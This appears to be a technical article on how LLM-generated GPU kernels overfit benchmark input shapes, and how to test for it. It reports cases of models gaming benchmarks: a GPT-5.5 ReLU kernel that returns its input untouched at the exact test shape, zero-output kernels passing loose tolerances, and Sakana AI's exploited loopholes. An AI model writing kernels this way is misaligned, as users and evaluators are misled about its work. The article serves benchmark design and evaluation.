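# Overfitting of LLM-generated GPU kernels to benchmark input shapes, and how to test for it

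## GPU kernels, input shapes and automated optimisation

A GPU kernel is a program that runs in parallel on a graphics processing unit (GPU) and performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, or a fused group of operations. Kernels account for most of the time a language model takes to answer, so faster kernels make the model cheaper to run. For years specialist engineers wrote the important kernels by hand. Language models now write and tune kernels too, inside automated loops that run each candidate on a short list of inputs and keep the fastest one that produces correct output.

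A kernel that scores well on a benchmark's short list of input shapes may be wrong or slow on other sizes it is supposed to handle. This failure is shape overfitting. It can arise because input size affects both how a kernel splits up its work and how fast the hardware can do that work.

### Threads, blocks and tiles

Launching a kernel starts many threads, often millions, which all run the same code on different data. The *Programming Model* chapter of NVIDIA's programming guide describes how these threads are grouped into blocks of equal size, which together form a grid. Each block runs on one of the GPU's tens or hundreds of streaming multiprocessors. The blocks may run in any order, so no block can rely on the result of another.

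Each multiprocessor has a small amount of very fast memory. Registers hold values for a single thread, and shared memory holds values that all the threads in a block can read and write. If a block needs more registers than the multiprocessor has, the kernel will not launch.

Programmers therefore cut large arrays into tiles, pieces small enough to work on in fast memory. A block, the unit of execution, may work through many tiles. NVIDIA's tile programming system fixes the size of a tile when the kernel compiles and requires each of its dimensions to be a power of two. To cover an M × N array with m × n tiles, a kernel needs M/m rows and N/n columns of tiles, both rounded up.

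NVIDIA's *Writing Tile Kernels* gives the example of a 10 by 16 array cut into 2 by 4 tiles, which fit exactly in a grid of 5 by 4 tiles. If the array has an eleventh row, the grid must be rounded up to six rows of tiles, and the bottom half of the last row hangs over the edge. The kernel then has to mask the overhang by filling the missing elements with a harmless value such as zero when it loads a tile, and discarding anything it would write outside the array. NVIDIA recommends leaving out the mask when the tiles divide the array exactly. In C++, an unmasked access that crosses the edge has an undefined result.

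The input shape, meaning the dimensions of the arrays given to the kernel, also determines how much of the GPU does useful work. NVIDIA's *Efficient GEMM* describes this for general matrix multiplication (GEMM). If the output matrix has few rows or few columns, part of each block's tile may fall outside it, leaving some threads with no useful work. If it has few of both, there may be too few blocks to occupy all the multiprocessors, even when each output element is a long sum. The usual remedy is to split those sums among several blocks and combine the partial results. Programmers can also tune the tile size to the matrix dimensions, but a size that suits one matrix may suit another badly.

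### The roofline limit

No kernel can finish before the hardware has done the arithmetic and moved the data. The roofline model turns these two limits into a lower bound on running time:

minimum time = the larger of (arithmetic operations ÷ peak compute rate) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

Accelerated Computing's *Understanding the Roofline Model* explains that the model's name comes from the graph of its two limits, which looks like the outline of a roof.

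The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* post announced an update to KernelBench, a widely used benchmark of AI-written kernels, and includes a worked example of the minimum time an NVIDIA H100 needs to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in the 16-bit number format BF16. The product needs about 137 billion operations, which take at least 0.138 milliseconds at the chip's peak of 990 trillion operations per second. Reading both inputs and writing the output moves about 96 MB, which takes at least 0.029 milliseconds at 3.35 TB per second. Arithmetic is therefore the bottleneck and sets the minimum time, so a measured time below 0.138 milliseconds is reason to suspect a mistake or a cheat.

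If the first matrix has only one row, the product needs about 34 million operations, which take 0.00003 milliseconds by the same arithmetic. But the GPU must still read the whole second matrix, about 32 MB, which takes about 0.01 milliseconds. Memory traffic is now the bottleneck, so optimising the arithmetic would not make the operation faster. Changing the input shape has therefore changed the optimisation problem, even though the operation is the same.

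### Why one operation meets many shapes

A language model's designers fix some of its dimensions, such as the width of its layers. Others change as the model runs, including batch size (the number of requests processed together) and sequence length (the number of tokens, or word pieces, in each request). A chat service may process one short question at night and dozens of long documents at noon, and the same attention kernel has to handle both.

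Xing, Zhai and colleagues (2026) state in *FlashInfer-Bench* that kernel optimisation is highly sensitive to factors including batch and sequence lengths, hardware and number format. Their benchmark covers the kernels used to serve language models and marks each dimension of a task as constant or variable. To find realistic values for the variable dimensions, they ran three open models in a common serving engine on a public collection of chat prompts and recorded the inputs to each kernel. They kept about 50 workloads per kernel after removing near-duplicates.

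NVIDIA's benchmark *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) typically uses batch sizes from 1 to 64 and sequence lengths from 128 to 8,192. A kernel that accepted every whole number in both ranges would have to handle 516,160 different shapes, without counting variations in number format or the distribution of input values.

A configuration is an input shape together with such other settings. A kernel's declared domain is the set of all configurations on which it is specified to work. The measured shapes are those on which a search loop or leaderboard checks and times the kernel, and they usually cover a very small part of the domain.

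### One turn of the search loop

Systems that optimise kernels share much the same basic cycle of proposing, testing and selecting, but they differ a good deal in organisation. The survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (Yu, Zang et al., 2026) describes some that repeatedly revise a single kernel, some that evolve a population of kernels by mutation and crossover, and some that divide planning, coding and debugging among several agents.

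Suppose the search starts from a seed kernel, a working version used as the baseline for its gains, and measures performance on three input shapes. The language model receives the code to improve, often with error messages and timings from earlier attempts, and proposes a new version. The harness, the program that runs the tests, compiles it. If compilation fails, the compiler's message goes back to the model and the cycle starts again.

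If the code compiles, the harness checks correctness. It generates random input values, runs the candidate and a trusted reference on them, and compares the two outputs element by element. Exact equality would be too strict, because computers round after each addition, and a kernel that adds the same numbers in another order will differ in the last digits. The harness therefore allows a tolerance. In the rule that Xing and colleagues use, an output y passes against a reference value r if

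|y − r| ≤ a + b × |r|

where a is the absolute tolerance and b the relative one. With both set to 0.01 and a reference value of 2, anything from 1.97 to 2.03 passes.

A loose tolerance can let wrong outputs pass when the correct values are close to zero. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) found that an all-zero output passed the check on 4 of 60 single-operation problems in KernelBench. Two kernels in their own results had passed because of this before they noticed. One of them, with a recorded speedup of 283x, had written 0.3% of its output.

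If a candidate passes, the harness runs it a few times to warm up the GPU and then averages the times of many further runs. Lin and colleagues, for example, use 10 warm-up runs and 50 timed runs in each of three trials. They also lock the GPU's clock speed and clear its cache before every timed run, so that leftover data cannot make the kernel run faster.

Next, the selection step makes the candidate the new starting point if it is correct and faster than the best kernel so far on the measured shapes. Lin and colleagues ran the cycle with several agents at once. After each round, they gathered all the valid kernels and let the next group of agents build on any of them. At the end, they kept the fastest kernel for each problem.

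### Speedup and the geometric mean

Speedup is the baseline running time divided by the new kernel's running time. If the baseline takes 2 milliseconds and the new kernel takes 1, the speedup is 2. A value below 1 means a slowdown. With several shapes there are several speedups, and a benchmark usually needs one number. Here is a made-up case:

| Input shape | Baseline | New kernel | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
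| 2,048 × 4,096 | 20 µs | 10 µs | 2.0 |
| 8,192 × 4,096 | 80 µs | 20 µs | 4.0 |
| 2,048 × 4,100 | 20 µs | 40 µs | 0.5 |

The geometric mean of n speedups is the nth root of their product. For speedups of 2, 4 and 0.5, the product is 4 and the geometric mean is about 1.59, while the ordinary average is about 2.17. The geometric mean suits ratios better because a doubling and a halving of speed average to 1.

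The geometric mean can still mislead. It is 1.59 here even though the kernel runs at half speed on one of the three shapes, and it would have been 2.83 if that shape had not been tested. It also gives every shape the same weight, however often each one occurs in practice.

### KernelBench and its successors

Much of the work on AI-written kernels follows the design introduced in *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). *KernelBench* has 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library: 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations that a kernel might fuse, and 50 complete neural networks. Each task is a short program containing the operation to speed up and a function that generates the test inputs. The language model has to return a faster replacement.

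One of the tasks multiplies a 256 × 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 × 256 matrix. The code hardcodes these dimensions, and the standard prompt includes all of the code, including the input generator. The prompt therefore gives the model the exact shape on which the harness will test its kernel and shows how the harness will draw the random values.

The harness checks each kernel on five sets of random values, all of the same shape, and then averages 100 timed runs. The main score is the share of tasks on which a kernel is both correct and faster than PyTorch by more than a chosen factor. To check whether five sets were enough, Ouyang and colleagues tested 100 generated kernels on 100 sets each. Fifty kernels passed every time, and those that gave wrong values failed every time, so the extra sets revealed no new errors. This is decent evidence that a few random sets will catch ordinary numerical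 errors at one shape, but it doesn't show whether a kernel is correct at other shapes, because the shape never changed.

*KernelBench* deliberately fixes the input shape for each problem. According to the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's announcement, the designers wanted to produce specialised kernels quickly and cheaply, so they did not require kernels to work across all possible shapes. They also set both tolerances at 0.01, which they called generous. Whether a kernel tuned to one shape deserves full credit is still disputed.

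The 2025 scores are now out of date. The best models then beat PyTorch on fewer than a fifth of the tasks at the first attempt, though ten rounds of feedback doubled DeepSeek-R1's success rate on the chains of operations, from 36% to 72%. By September 2026, Agarwal and colleagues had used a frontier model to write correct kernels for 91.1% of the single-operation problems they tried. Making kernels fast has been harder. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) timed kernels against PyTorch with its faster matrix-multiplication mode switched on. The best of the seven models tested solved 98.4% of the problems, but the geometric mean of its speedups was 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

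The benchmark has also changed. Dozens of the original tasks finished within microseconds, where the fixed overhead of launching a kernel can hide differences in quality. For version 0.1, the Stanford group rescaled the inputs so that tasks in the first two levels would take 1 to 15 milliseconds on an H100. The task for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. The update also offers more varied distributions of input values. Zhang and colleagues likewise vary the values, by scaling them up or down and flipping their signs, but deliberately keep the shapes fixed.

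Several later benchmarks use more than one shape per task. SOL-ExecBench has 235 problems, most with 16 workloads each, and *SOLAR* (2026) puts the total at 3,957 workloads. BackendBench, which tests replacements for PyTorch's built-in operators, takes its shapes from models published on Hugging Face. robust-kbench extends KernelBench with tougher tests. FlashInfer-Bench has about 50 workloads per kernel and also keeps some workloads hidden from people who submit to its public leaderboard.

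## Legitimate specialisation and overfitting

A kernel that fails only on shapes it will never be given does no harm. Deciding whether a kernel overfits therefore requires a specification of the shapes it should handle, which can't be determined from the code alone.

### The declared domain

Xing and colleagues write such specifications in machine-readable form. Each task in FlashInfer-Bench has a definition that lists the input and output arrays with their number formats and dimensions, and includes a plain PyTorch function that computes the correct result. One definition covers matrix multiplications in which two of the dimensions are always 4,096 and the third varies. A kernel for this task is allowed to hard-code both 4,096s. If it also hard-codes the third dimension, it will violate its specification as soon as that dimension changes.

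They prefer narrow definitions, ideally each covering a single layer of a single model. A narrow domain leaves more room for optimisation and makes it clear which kernel to call. When behaviour has to differ, they write a new definition instead of adding a switch to an old one. They also give each combination of fixed dimensions its own definition, so eight kernel types became 41 definitions. Lin and colleagues use a similar format, which also allows a dimension to be an expression.

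KernelBench's declared domain is narrower still. Ouyang and colleagues write that the input generator in each task specifies "the exact input tensors that the kernel needs to handle". Taken literally, this limits the domain to the single shape that the benchmark measures. Shape overfitting is then impossible by definition, because the domain contains no other shape on which a kernel could fail. But a reader who sees that a model wrote a faster ReLU will probably assume that the kernel works on arrays of more than one size.

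*Stateless Language Agents* (2026), a study of long-running automated research, uses a prompt that specifies which dimensions are fixed and which vary, with instructions to write a kernel that is correct and fast across the whole range, "not tuned to one shape". The score still comes from a numbered list of shapes in the prompt, so a kernel that handled only those shapes well could get full marks even if it were slow or incorrect elsewhere in the range.

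### Correct elsewhere, fast elsewhere

A kernel's correctness generalises if its output stays within tolerance on every configuration in the declared domain, including those outside the measured set, so a single counterexample shows that it doesn't. A speedup can generalise to a greater or lesser degree, and judging how well it does requires a baseline and a way to weight the shapes. One simple measure is the geometric mean speedup on new shapes divided by the geometric mean speedup on the measured ones. A ratio near 1 means that the gain carries over.

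*ForgeStencil* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for AI-written stencil kernels, which update each point of a grid from its neighbours. The mean speedup was 4.11 on cubic grids and 4.04 on long slabs and thin rectangular grids, a ratio of 0.98. The paper describes the slabs as unseen shapes that the tuning did not target, which is hard to reconcile with its report that the search loop timed slabs and kept a separate variant of one kernel for them. The ratio is therefore weak evidence about performance on new shapes.

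Since a kernel can keep its correctness and lose its speed, there are four cases to distinguish:

| Kernel | On the measured shapes | Elsewhere in the declared domain |
|---|---|---|
| General | Correct and fast | Correct and fast |
| Specialised, with a sound guard and fallback | Correct and fast | Correct, at about the baseline's speed |
| Overfitted in speed | Correct and fast | Correct but slow |
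| Overfitted in correctness | Correct and fast | Wrong, with no error message |

A kernel for GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, probably generalises to other input sizes. Zhang and colleagues found that it ran 8.5 times as fast as PyTorch because it does in one pass what PyTorch does in seven. It takes the array's length at run time and applies the same operation to every element, so the speedup should be about the same on most large arrays, though they timed it on only one.

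A correctness test does not detect a kernel that is slower than it needs to be. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), language models wrote kernels for three operations at ten input sizes each, with the size stated in the prompt. The share of correct kernels hardly changed with the size, and neither did the tile settings. For matrix multiplication, three tile values accounted for up to 78% of the kernels. Since the best tile size depends on the matrix, some of these kernels were probably slower than necessary.

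A guard is a check that sends a specialised kernel only the shapes it supports and sends all other shapes to a general kernel, called the fallback. Xing and colleagues built a tool that does this inside a serving engine. Before the engine starts, the tool builds an index of the fastest validated kernel for each recorded shape. On each call, it looks up the shape in the index, with the engine's original function as the fallback. The lookup takes 1 to 2 microseconds. The normalisation kernel they tried it on ran for only about 11 microseconds, but the lookup slowed whole requests by less than 0.8%.

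A guard is sound only if the specialised kernel is correct on every input the guard accepts and the fallback is correct on all others. Programs that choose between kernels by shape can fail to meet this condition. In Xing and colleagues' tests of AI-written kernels, nearly all the failures were compilation errors, but the few numerical errors came mainly from kernels that miscalculated the padding for large inputs.

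### The case for keeping the shape fixed

In an appendix to *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang and colleagues defend their decision to vary the input values but not the shapes. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A fast kernel depends on choices made before it runs, such as the number of threads in a block, the amount of shared memory, the width of each load and the size of the tiles.
2. Good choices require knowledge of the array dimensions.
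3. Building known dimensions into the code is therefore a normal optimisation, and the main reason why hand-written kernels outperform general libraries.
4. Tests on other shapes would penalise this optimisation. They would measure "robustness to shape changes rather than optimization quality".
5. Exploiting the test values is different, because it gives wrong results on valid inputs and has no engineering justification.

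They conclude that hidden tests should change the values and leave the shapes alone.

Their example is a KernelBench task that applies a convolution and then five more operations. The last, LogSumExp, takes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials across 64 channels. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that fuses everything after the convolution into a single loop over the channels, and it ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. The loop's upper limit is the constant 64. Zhang and colleagues explain that a constant lets the compiler unroll the loop fully and keep the intermediate results in registers. They argue that much of the benefit of fusion would be lost if the limit were known only at run time.

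The loop also contains a check that stops it early if the input has fewer than 64 channels. Assuming that the rest of the kernel adapts to the channel count, this is what happens at three different sizes:

| Channels in the input | Channels the loop adds up | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | Correct |
| 64 | 64 | Correct |
| 96 | The first 64 | Wrong, because 32 channels are missing |

If every channel holds the same value v, the correct output for 96 channels is v + ln 96, or about v + 4.56, but the kernel returns v + ln 64, or about v + 4.16. The difference is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Zhang and colleagues allow an absolute and a relative error of 0.001 each, so a test at 96 channels would catch the mistake unless the correct output were larger than about 400. Without such a test, the mistake would be hard to notice, because the kernel raises no error and its output has the right dimensions,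 since LogSumExp reduces any number of channels to one.

The first three steps of the argument are sound engineering, but the example does not measure them. The figure of 2.2 comes from comparing the fused kernel with PyTorch, which runs the operations one at a time. Without a comparison to an otherwise identical kernel with a variable loop limit, we cannot tell how much of the gain came from the constant and how much from fusion.

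The fourth step is weaker because it doesn't separate correctness from speed. A correctness test at 96 channels penalises only kernels that give a wrong answer there. GPT-5.5 could have added one comparison before the launch to send any input with more than 64 channels to PyTorch. The kernel would then have passed while keeping its constant and almost all of its speed. The argument is much stronger for a speed test at 96 channels, which would penalise a kernel for being specialised.

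### What two AI judges made of it

Zhang and colleagues also had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, review the code of 453 kernels that had passed their hidden tests and still beat PyTorch. Each model classified every kernel as legitimate, one of three types of hack, or uncertain. Both models flagged the same six kernels. Claude alone flagged another eight and GPT-5.5 alone another 34, which left 405 that neither flagged.

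The 64-channel kernel was among the six. Both judges called it a hack because it would silently skip any channels beyond 64. They said much the same of a kernel for a vision transformer, a type of image model. That kernel ran 1.7 times as fast as PyTorch, but its loops stop at 128, the layer width in the test configuration. At a width of 512, they would add only the first quarter of the terms in each sum. GPT-5.5, one of the two judges, had written both kernels.

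After reviewing the code by hand, Zhang and colleagues reclassified both kernels as legitimate. They reasoned that the kernels were correct for the configuration in the task and that a human engineer would have used the same technique. The judges had applied a stricter standard than the benchmark does.

That standard came from the judges' instructions, which were to consider whether a kernel would give the right answer for any input, including shapes and values that the test never used. Their agreement shows that the two kernels break this rule, but it is not evidence that the rule is right. The reclassification is also easier to accept for the 64-channel kernel than for the other. In the vision transformer task, the reference code sets the default width to 512 and only the test configuration changes it to 128, so an engineer reading that code could reasonably expect a replacement to work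 at 512.

The other four flagged kernels remained hacks. One, by Gemini 3 Flash, replaced the final step of a normalisation with a constant. The constant is correct only if every cluster has received some of the input, so the kernel can fail even at the shape stated in the task. In practice, Zhang and colleagues treat a kernel as a hack if it can be wrong at the stated shape, and as specialised if it is wrong only at other shapes.

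### A shortcut behind a shape check

Their clearest example of a hack is a ReLU kernel, also by GPT-5.5. The task supplies an array of 4,096 by 393,216 numbers, all between 0 and 1. ReLU leaves such numbers unchanged, so the correct output for every test input is the input itself. The kernel returns the array untouched if it has exactly these dimensions, and runs a proper ReLU otherwise. The shortcut avoids reading and writing 1.6 billion numbers, which is how it achieved a reported speedup of 374x. The kernel failed when Zhang and colleagues flipped the signs of the inputs.

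This code has a guard and a correct fallback, but the guard is unsound because the fast path gives wrong answers for negative numbers at the one shape the guard accepts. A guard that checks only shape is sound only if the fast path works for every permitted value at that shape.

Zhang and colleagues correctly point out that tests on other shapes would have missed this hack, because the kernel runs the proper ReLU on any other shape. This is a good reason to vary the values. But the 64-channel loop passed their own tests, which vary only the values. A tester has to vary both shapes and values to catch both kernels.

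Zhang and colleagues treat the input generator as binding for shapes but only as a sample for values, even though it sets both the shape of the array and the range of the numbers in it. If the generator defines the declared domain for both, the ReLU kernel that returns its input is correct throughout that domain and is just very well specialised.

There is a practical reason to treat specialisation on shape differently from specialisation on values: a sound guard on shape takes little time to run. A program can read an array's dimensions without reading its contents, and a model's designers fix many of those dimensions in advance. To check that 1.6 billion numbers are all non-negative, a program would have to read every one, which is about half of the memory traffic of ReLU itself. A sound guard on values would therefore often use up a good part of the time that the specialisation saved.

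### Holding a kernel to its claim

In *Kernel Contracts*, Veit (2026) proposes that developers write down what a kernel is meant to do in a contract that includes the permitted inputs, the reference that defines a correct result, the tolerance and the test procedure. Without a contract, he argues, two kernels may give different results while each is correct under its own unstated assumptions.

One of his rules is that a kernel presented as supporting a class of shapes must meet its contract at every shape in the class, and testers must check it on held-out shapes that were not in the benchmark. For a matrix multiplication kernel meant to accept any dimensions, they would test random dimensions outside the benchmark's list. A kernel whose loop always covers 64 channels would break this rule if it were described as working for any number of channels.

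Veit allows a kernel to claim support for only some inputs. In his example of a contract for FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, the supported head sizes (the lengths of the vectors that attention compares) are 64, 128 and 256. For any other size, the kernel must report that the size is unsupported. He describes a kernel that violates this contract by returning a wrong result, with no error, for a head size of 96. His proposed test tries the sizes immediately above and below each supported one, such as 63 and 65, but does not try 96.

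The difference from Zhang and colleagues is therefore smaller than it first appears, since both positions would accept a kernel that works only at 64 channels. A contract like FlashAttention-3's would also require such a kernel to reject an input with 96 channels, which GPT-5.5's kernel does not do.

Veit's evidence that broken shape claims are common is weak. He cites kernels from Sakana AI's automated system, whose average speedup on 200 KernelBench tasks fell from 3.13x to 1.49x once researchers removed the contaminated tasks. But the exploits he lists include skipping redundant operations, hardcoding outputs and making assumptions about a model's weights. The drop reflects many kinds of benchmark loopholes, so we can't use it to estimate how often kernels fail on new shapes.

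### Specialising on purpose

Engineers also have commercial reasons to want kernels that work on only a few shapes. Li, Khudia and Jin, in *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*, ask why a billion-parameter model and a trillion-parameter model should share a kernel if software can write a separate one for each. They work at Databricks, a data and AI company, so this is a vendor's account of its own system, Proteus. They report kernels for Qwen 3.5 122B that ran 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best available in vLLM, a popular serving engine.

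In one detailed example, Proteus optimised a kernel for the step in which the model updates its internal state and produces output. The baseline took 0.025 milliseconds, and Proteus first produced a correct but slower version. It then divided the search by shape instead of looking for one kernel to cover every shape. The version for single requests reached a speedup of 1.5, and the one for batches of four reached 1.6. Both are below the range that the company advertises, so that range must come from other kernels.

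Li and colleagues describe the batch-of-four kernel as safe for its particular shape but not as a universal replacement. They plan to combine such kernels into a production kernel that uses each one only for the shape on which it was shown to work. This is meant to prevent a failure they also saw, in which one candidate performed well on the input sizes in the visible tests but poorly on other sizes. Proteus now keeps some of its tests hidden.

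Chen and colleagues use the term "generality tax" for the speed lost when one implementation has to serve many cases. They argue that engineers accept this loss because writing a separate kernel for every case cost too much, and that AI agents have removed most of that cost. Their specialised kernels beat the best public alternative in all 37 cases they compared on an NVIDIA A100. In the 13 comparisons where both implementations used 32-bit numbers, the geometric mean speedup was 2.35×.

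Even so, their system did not always end up with more kernels. For one family of stencils, it tried about sixteen candidates and kept two, one of which handled runs of both four and eight time steps. Separate kernels for the two lengths would have added code to maintain without making the runs faster.

### Whether a declared domain settles the dispute

The argument over the 64-channel kernel would mostly disappear if every task declared its domain before the search began and every kernel had to reject shapes it did not support. If the domain is 64 channels, the kernel needs one more comparison to reject anything larger, and both Veit and Zhang et al. could accept it. If the domain runs up to 128 channels, the kernel is wrong at 96 by either standard. Rejecting that input would be safer than returning a wrong number, but the kernel would still fail because its specification includes 96 channels,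 so it would need a fallback.

This only works if someone other than the optimiser sets the domain in advance. Otherwise a developer could justify any overfitted kernel by restricting its domain to the shapes it passed on. Veit lists a narrower claim among the acceptable remedies for a kernel that breaks its contract, which seems fair as long as the performance claim is narrowed too. The speedup of 2.2 would then be claimed only at 64 channels, rather than for the operation in general.

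*KernelShift* (2026), a benchmark of kernel optimisation across hardware generations, has a sensible procedure for this. An AI agent drafts each definition, but before writing the file it must question the user until the design is unambiguous and get explicit confirmation. The agent must then check that the definition declares every dimension it uses and includes a constraint for every variable dimension that depends on others. A similar procedure might have exposed the conflict between 128 and 512 in the vision transformer task before any model wrote a kernel for it.

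Knowing a specialised kernel's declared domain is not enough to decide how much credit it deserves for its speed. Suppose a kernel is 1.6 times as fast as the baseline for batches of four, like the one from Proteus, and its declared domain is every batch size from 1 to 64. A guard sends the other 63 sizes to the baseline with negligible overhead, and the kernel gives correct results for every size in the domain. Its speedup is 1.6 on a benchmark that measures only batches of four, but its geometric mean speedup is about 1.007 if all 64 sizes count equally.

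For a user, the gain depends on how often batches of four occur. If they account for a fraction p of the time that the operation takes under the baseline, and the kernel makes them s times as fast, then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

With p at 0.3 and s at 1.6, the overall speedup is about 1.13. The declared domain is the same in all three calculations. It defines which shapes the kernel has to handle, but judging the value of the kernel's speed also requires knowing how much each shape matters.

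## How a kernel becomes tied to particular shapes

Ordinary optimisations can tie a kernel to a few shapes. Depending on the optimisation, the kernel may stop with an error at other shapes, return a wrong answer, or run slowly. Users will notice an error but may miss a wrong answer or a slowdown.

### Constants in loops and buffers

The constant in the 64-channel kernel lets the compiler unroll the loop by writing out its body 64 times, without the counter or the limit check after each pass. If the loop indexes a small array, unrolling also makes those indices constant. An array generally needs constant indices to stay in registers, because a GPU can't select a register using a number computed at run time.

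A compiler can't fully unroll a loop with a variable limit, but it can still unroll it in groups of, say, four iterations and handle the remainder separately. The loss may therefore be smaller than Zhang and colleagues suggest.

An input larger than the constant gives a wrong answer with no error, as in the 64-channel kernel. If the input is smaller and the loop has no bounds check, the kernel reads past the end of the data and includes whatever values are stored there in its result.

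Fixed-size buffers also tie a kernel to particular shapes. Suppose a kernel reserves shared memory for 4,096 numbers and copies one row of a matrix into it. A row of 5,000 numbers overruns the buffer, which may corrupt other values the block is using or stop the kernel with an error. Hardware limits produce errors more reliably. A block on an NVIDIA GPU can have at most 1,024 threads, so a kernel that puts a whole row in one block and gives each column its own thread will not launch at 1,025 columns. The calling code still has to check for the error, or it will carry on with old data in the output array.

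The constant may not appear in the code. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted typical mistakes in working kernels to see which tests would catch them. One mistake made a matrix multiplication overwrite its running total at each step instead of adding to it. The answer is right as long as the loop runs only once, so the kernel has an implicit limit of one step.

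A benchmark with a single shape hides all of these mistakes if the constant matches the measured dimension.

### Partial tiles

When tiles don't fit an array exactly, kernels usually round the number of tiles up and mask the positions that fall outside the array. NVIDIA's *Predication* explains that using a smaller tile at the edge would be worse because the kernel would need loops of varying length, which make it harder to keep the threads in step and spread the work evenly. An array of 1,000 numbers, for example, would be split into seven tiles of 128 and one of 104.

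The right way to fill the empty positions depends on what the kernel does with them. Triton is a language for writing GPU kernels in Python, and the kernel in its tutorial *Matrix Multiplication* multiplies an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix. When a tile extends past the last row or column of the output, the kernel wraps around and reads real data from the start of the matrix. This is safe because a mask discards the extra results before the kernel writes them. Along K, every number the kernel reads goes into a sum, so the kernel fills the gap with zeros.

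If a programmer leaves out the mask along K, the kernel will often read the start of the next row, because rows usually sit one after another in memory. The sum is then wrong, but nothing crashes. A missing mask on the output is more dangerous because the kernel writes outside the array and may overwrite other data.

Filling the unused part of a tile with zeros can also produce wrong results. Softmax, which turns a row of numbers into proportions, divides the exponential of each number by the sum of the exponentials. If a row holds three zeros, each result should be 1/3. Suppose the tile has room for four numbers and the kernel fills the gap with another zero. The exponential of zero is 1, so the sum becomes 4 and each result becomes 1/4. The kernel should fill the gap with minus infinity, whose exponential is zero.

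Sarkar tested a softmax kernel with this mistake. It passed all ten tests at regular sizes but failed six of ten at sizes chosen to be near boundaries. The error appeared when rows were 3 numbers wide and disappeared when they were 256 wide, which filled the tile. The result shows that tests at regular sizes can miss such a bug, but it doesn't show how often language models write one, because the mistake was Sarkar's own.

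The tutorial's published kernel has masks, but it would pass the tutorial's correctness test without them. That test uses only 512 × 512 matrices, and every tile size the tutorial tries divides 512 exactly. The tutorial also times square matrices from 256 to 4,096 in steps of 128. Some of those sizes leave partial tiles in the output, though not along K, and the timing code doesn't check the answers.

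Boundary checks may reduce performance, according to Triton's *Block Pointer (Experimental)*, so there is some reason to delete them. If a search loop measures only shapes that are multiples of the tile size, an unmasked kernel passes every correctness check and may run slightly faster.

### Alignment and wide loads

A thread can load four 32-bit numbers with one instruction instead of four, which helps kernels that spend most of their time on memory traffic. The fast GELU kernel from the previous section does this. But the address of each group must be a multiple of 16 bytes.

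In a matrix with 4,096 columns of 32-bit numbers, each row takes up 16,384 bytes. That is a multiple of 16, so if the first row starts on a 16-byte boundary, all the others do too. With 4,098 columns, each row takes up 16,392 bytes, and the second row starts 8 bytes past a boundary. A 16-byte load from the start of that row will normally stop the kernel with a misaligned-address error.

Some kernels avoid the error by treating the whole array as one long list, which keeps every group aligned. They need separate code for any numbers left over at the end. Without it, a kernel that rounds the number of groups down leaves up to three numbers uncomputed.

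A well-written kernel checks the alignment and switches to narrower loads when necessary, which is slower. Alignment also affects matrix libraries. According to NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*, older versions of its cuBLAS library could use Tensor Cores, the GPU's units for matrix arithmetic, on 16-bit numbers only if the dimensions were multiples of 8. Version 11.0 removed the restriction and ran 2 to 4 times as fast when K was not a multiple of 8. Multiples of 8 were still the fastest, and NVIDIA recommends multiples of 64 on the A100.

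Benchmarks tend to use sizes such as 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192, which meet all of these conditions. An alignment assumption can therefore go undetected across many measured shapes if their dimensions are all divisible by a large power of two.

### Tiles, waves and one extra row

A correct kernel can slow down sharply when the input grows slightly. One cause is tile quantisation. A tile at the edge of the output takes as much arithmetic as a full one, even if little of that arithmetic is useful. NVIDIA gives the example of an output that fits exactly into four tiles of 128 by 128. Adding one row, or 0.39% more work, raises the number of tiles to six and increases the arithmetic by half.

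The other cause is wave quantisation. A GPU processes the tiles in waves, each limited to the number of tiles it can run at once. If one tile is left over, it needs another wave, during which most of the chip sits idle. NVIDIA measured this on an A100, which has 108 multiprocessors, using tiles of 256 by 128. Widening the output from 1,536 to 1,544 columns raised the number of tiles from 108 to 117 and roughly doubled the running time.

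Both effects appear in a matrix multiplication whose output has 1,408 rows and 1,536 columns. Assume that the GPU has 132 multiprocessors that each handle one 128 by 128 output tile at a time, and that all tiles take equally long.

1. The rows need 1,408 ÷ 128 = 11 tiles and the columns need 1,536 ÷ 128 = 12.
2. That makes 11 × 12 = 132 tiles, one for each multiprocessor, so the kernel finishes in one wave.
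3. With 1,409 rows, the kernel has to round 11.008 up to 12 rows of tiles, which makes 144 tiles.
4. The first wave handles 132 of them. The other 12 need a second wave, in which 120 multiprocessors have nothing to do.

The output has grown by 0.07% and the time has doubled.

Now suppose that the programmer calculates the number of tile rows as M / 128 instead of (M + 127) / 128, where M is the number of rows and both divisions drop the remainder. At 1,408 rows both formulas give 11. At 1,409 the first still gives 11 and the second gives 12. The kernel that rounds down therefore keeps to one wave, but it never computes the last row. A third version rounds up and leaves out the mask on the output:

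| Kernel | With 1,408 rows | With 1,409 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds up, with a mask | 132 tiles, one wave, correct | 144 tiles, two waves, correct |
| Rounds down | 132 tiles, one wave, correct | 132 tiles, one wave, last row missing |
| Rounds up, without a mask | 132 tiles, one wave, correct | 144 tiles, two waves, writes 127 rows past the end |

The kernel that rounds down is twice as fast as the correct one at 1,409 rows, but its output is wrong. A test at 1,408 rows can't distinguish the two, because at that size they do the same work and produce the same output. Timing the kernels at 1,409 rows while checking their output only at 1,408 would make the wrong kernel appear both correct and twice as fast.

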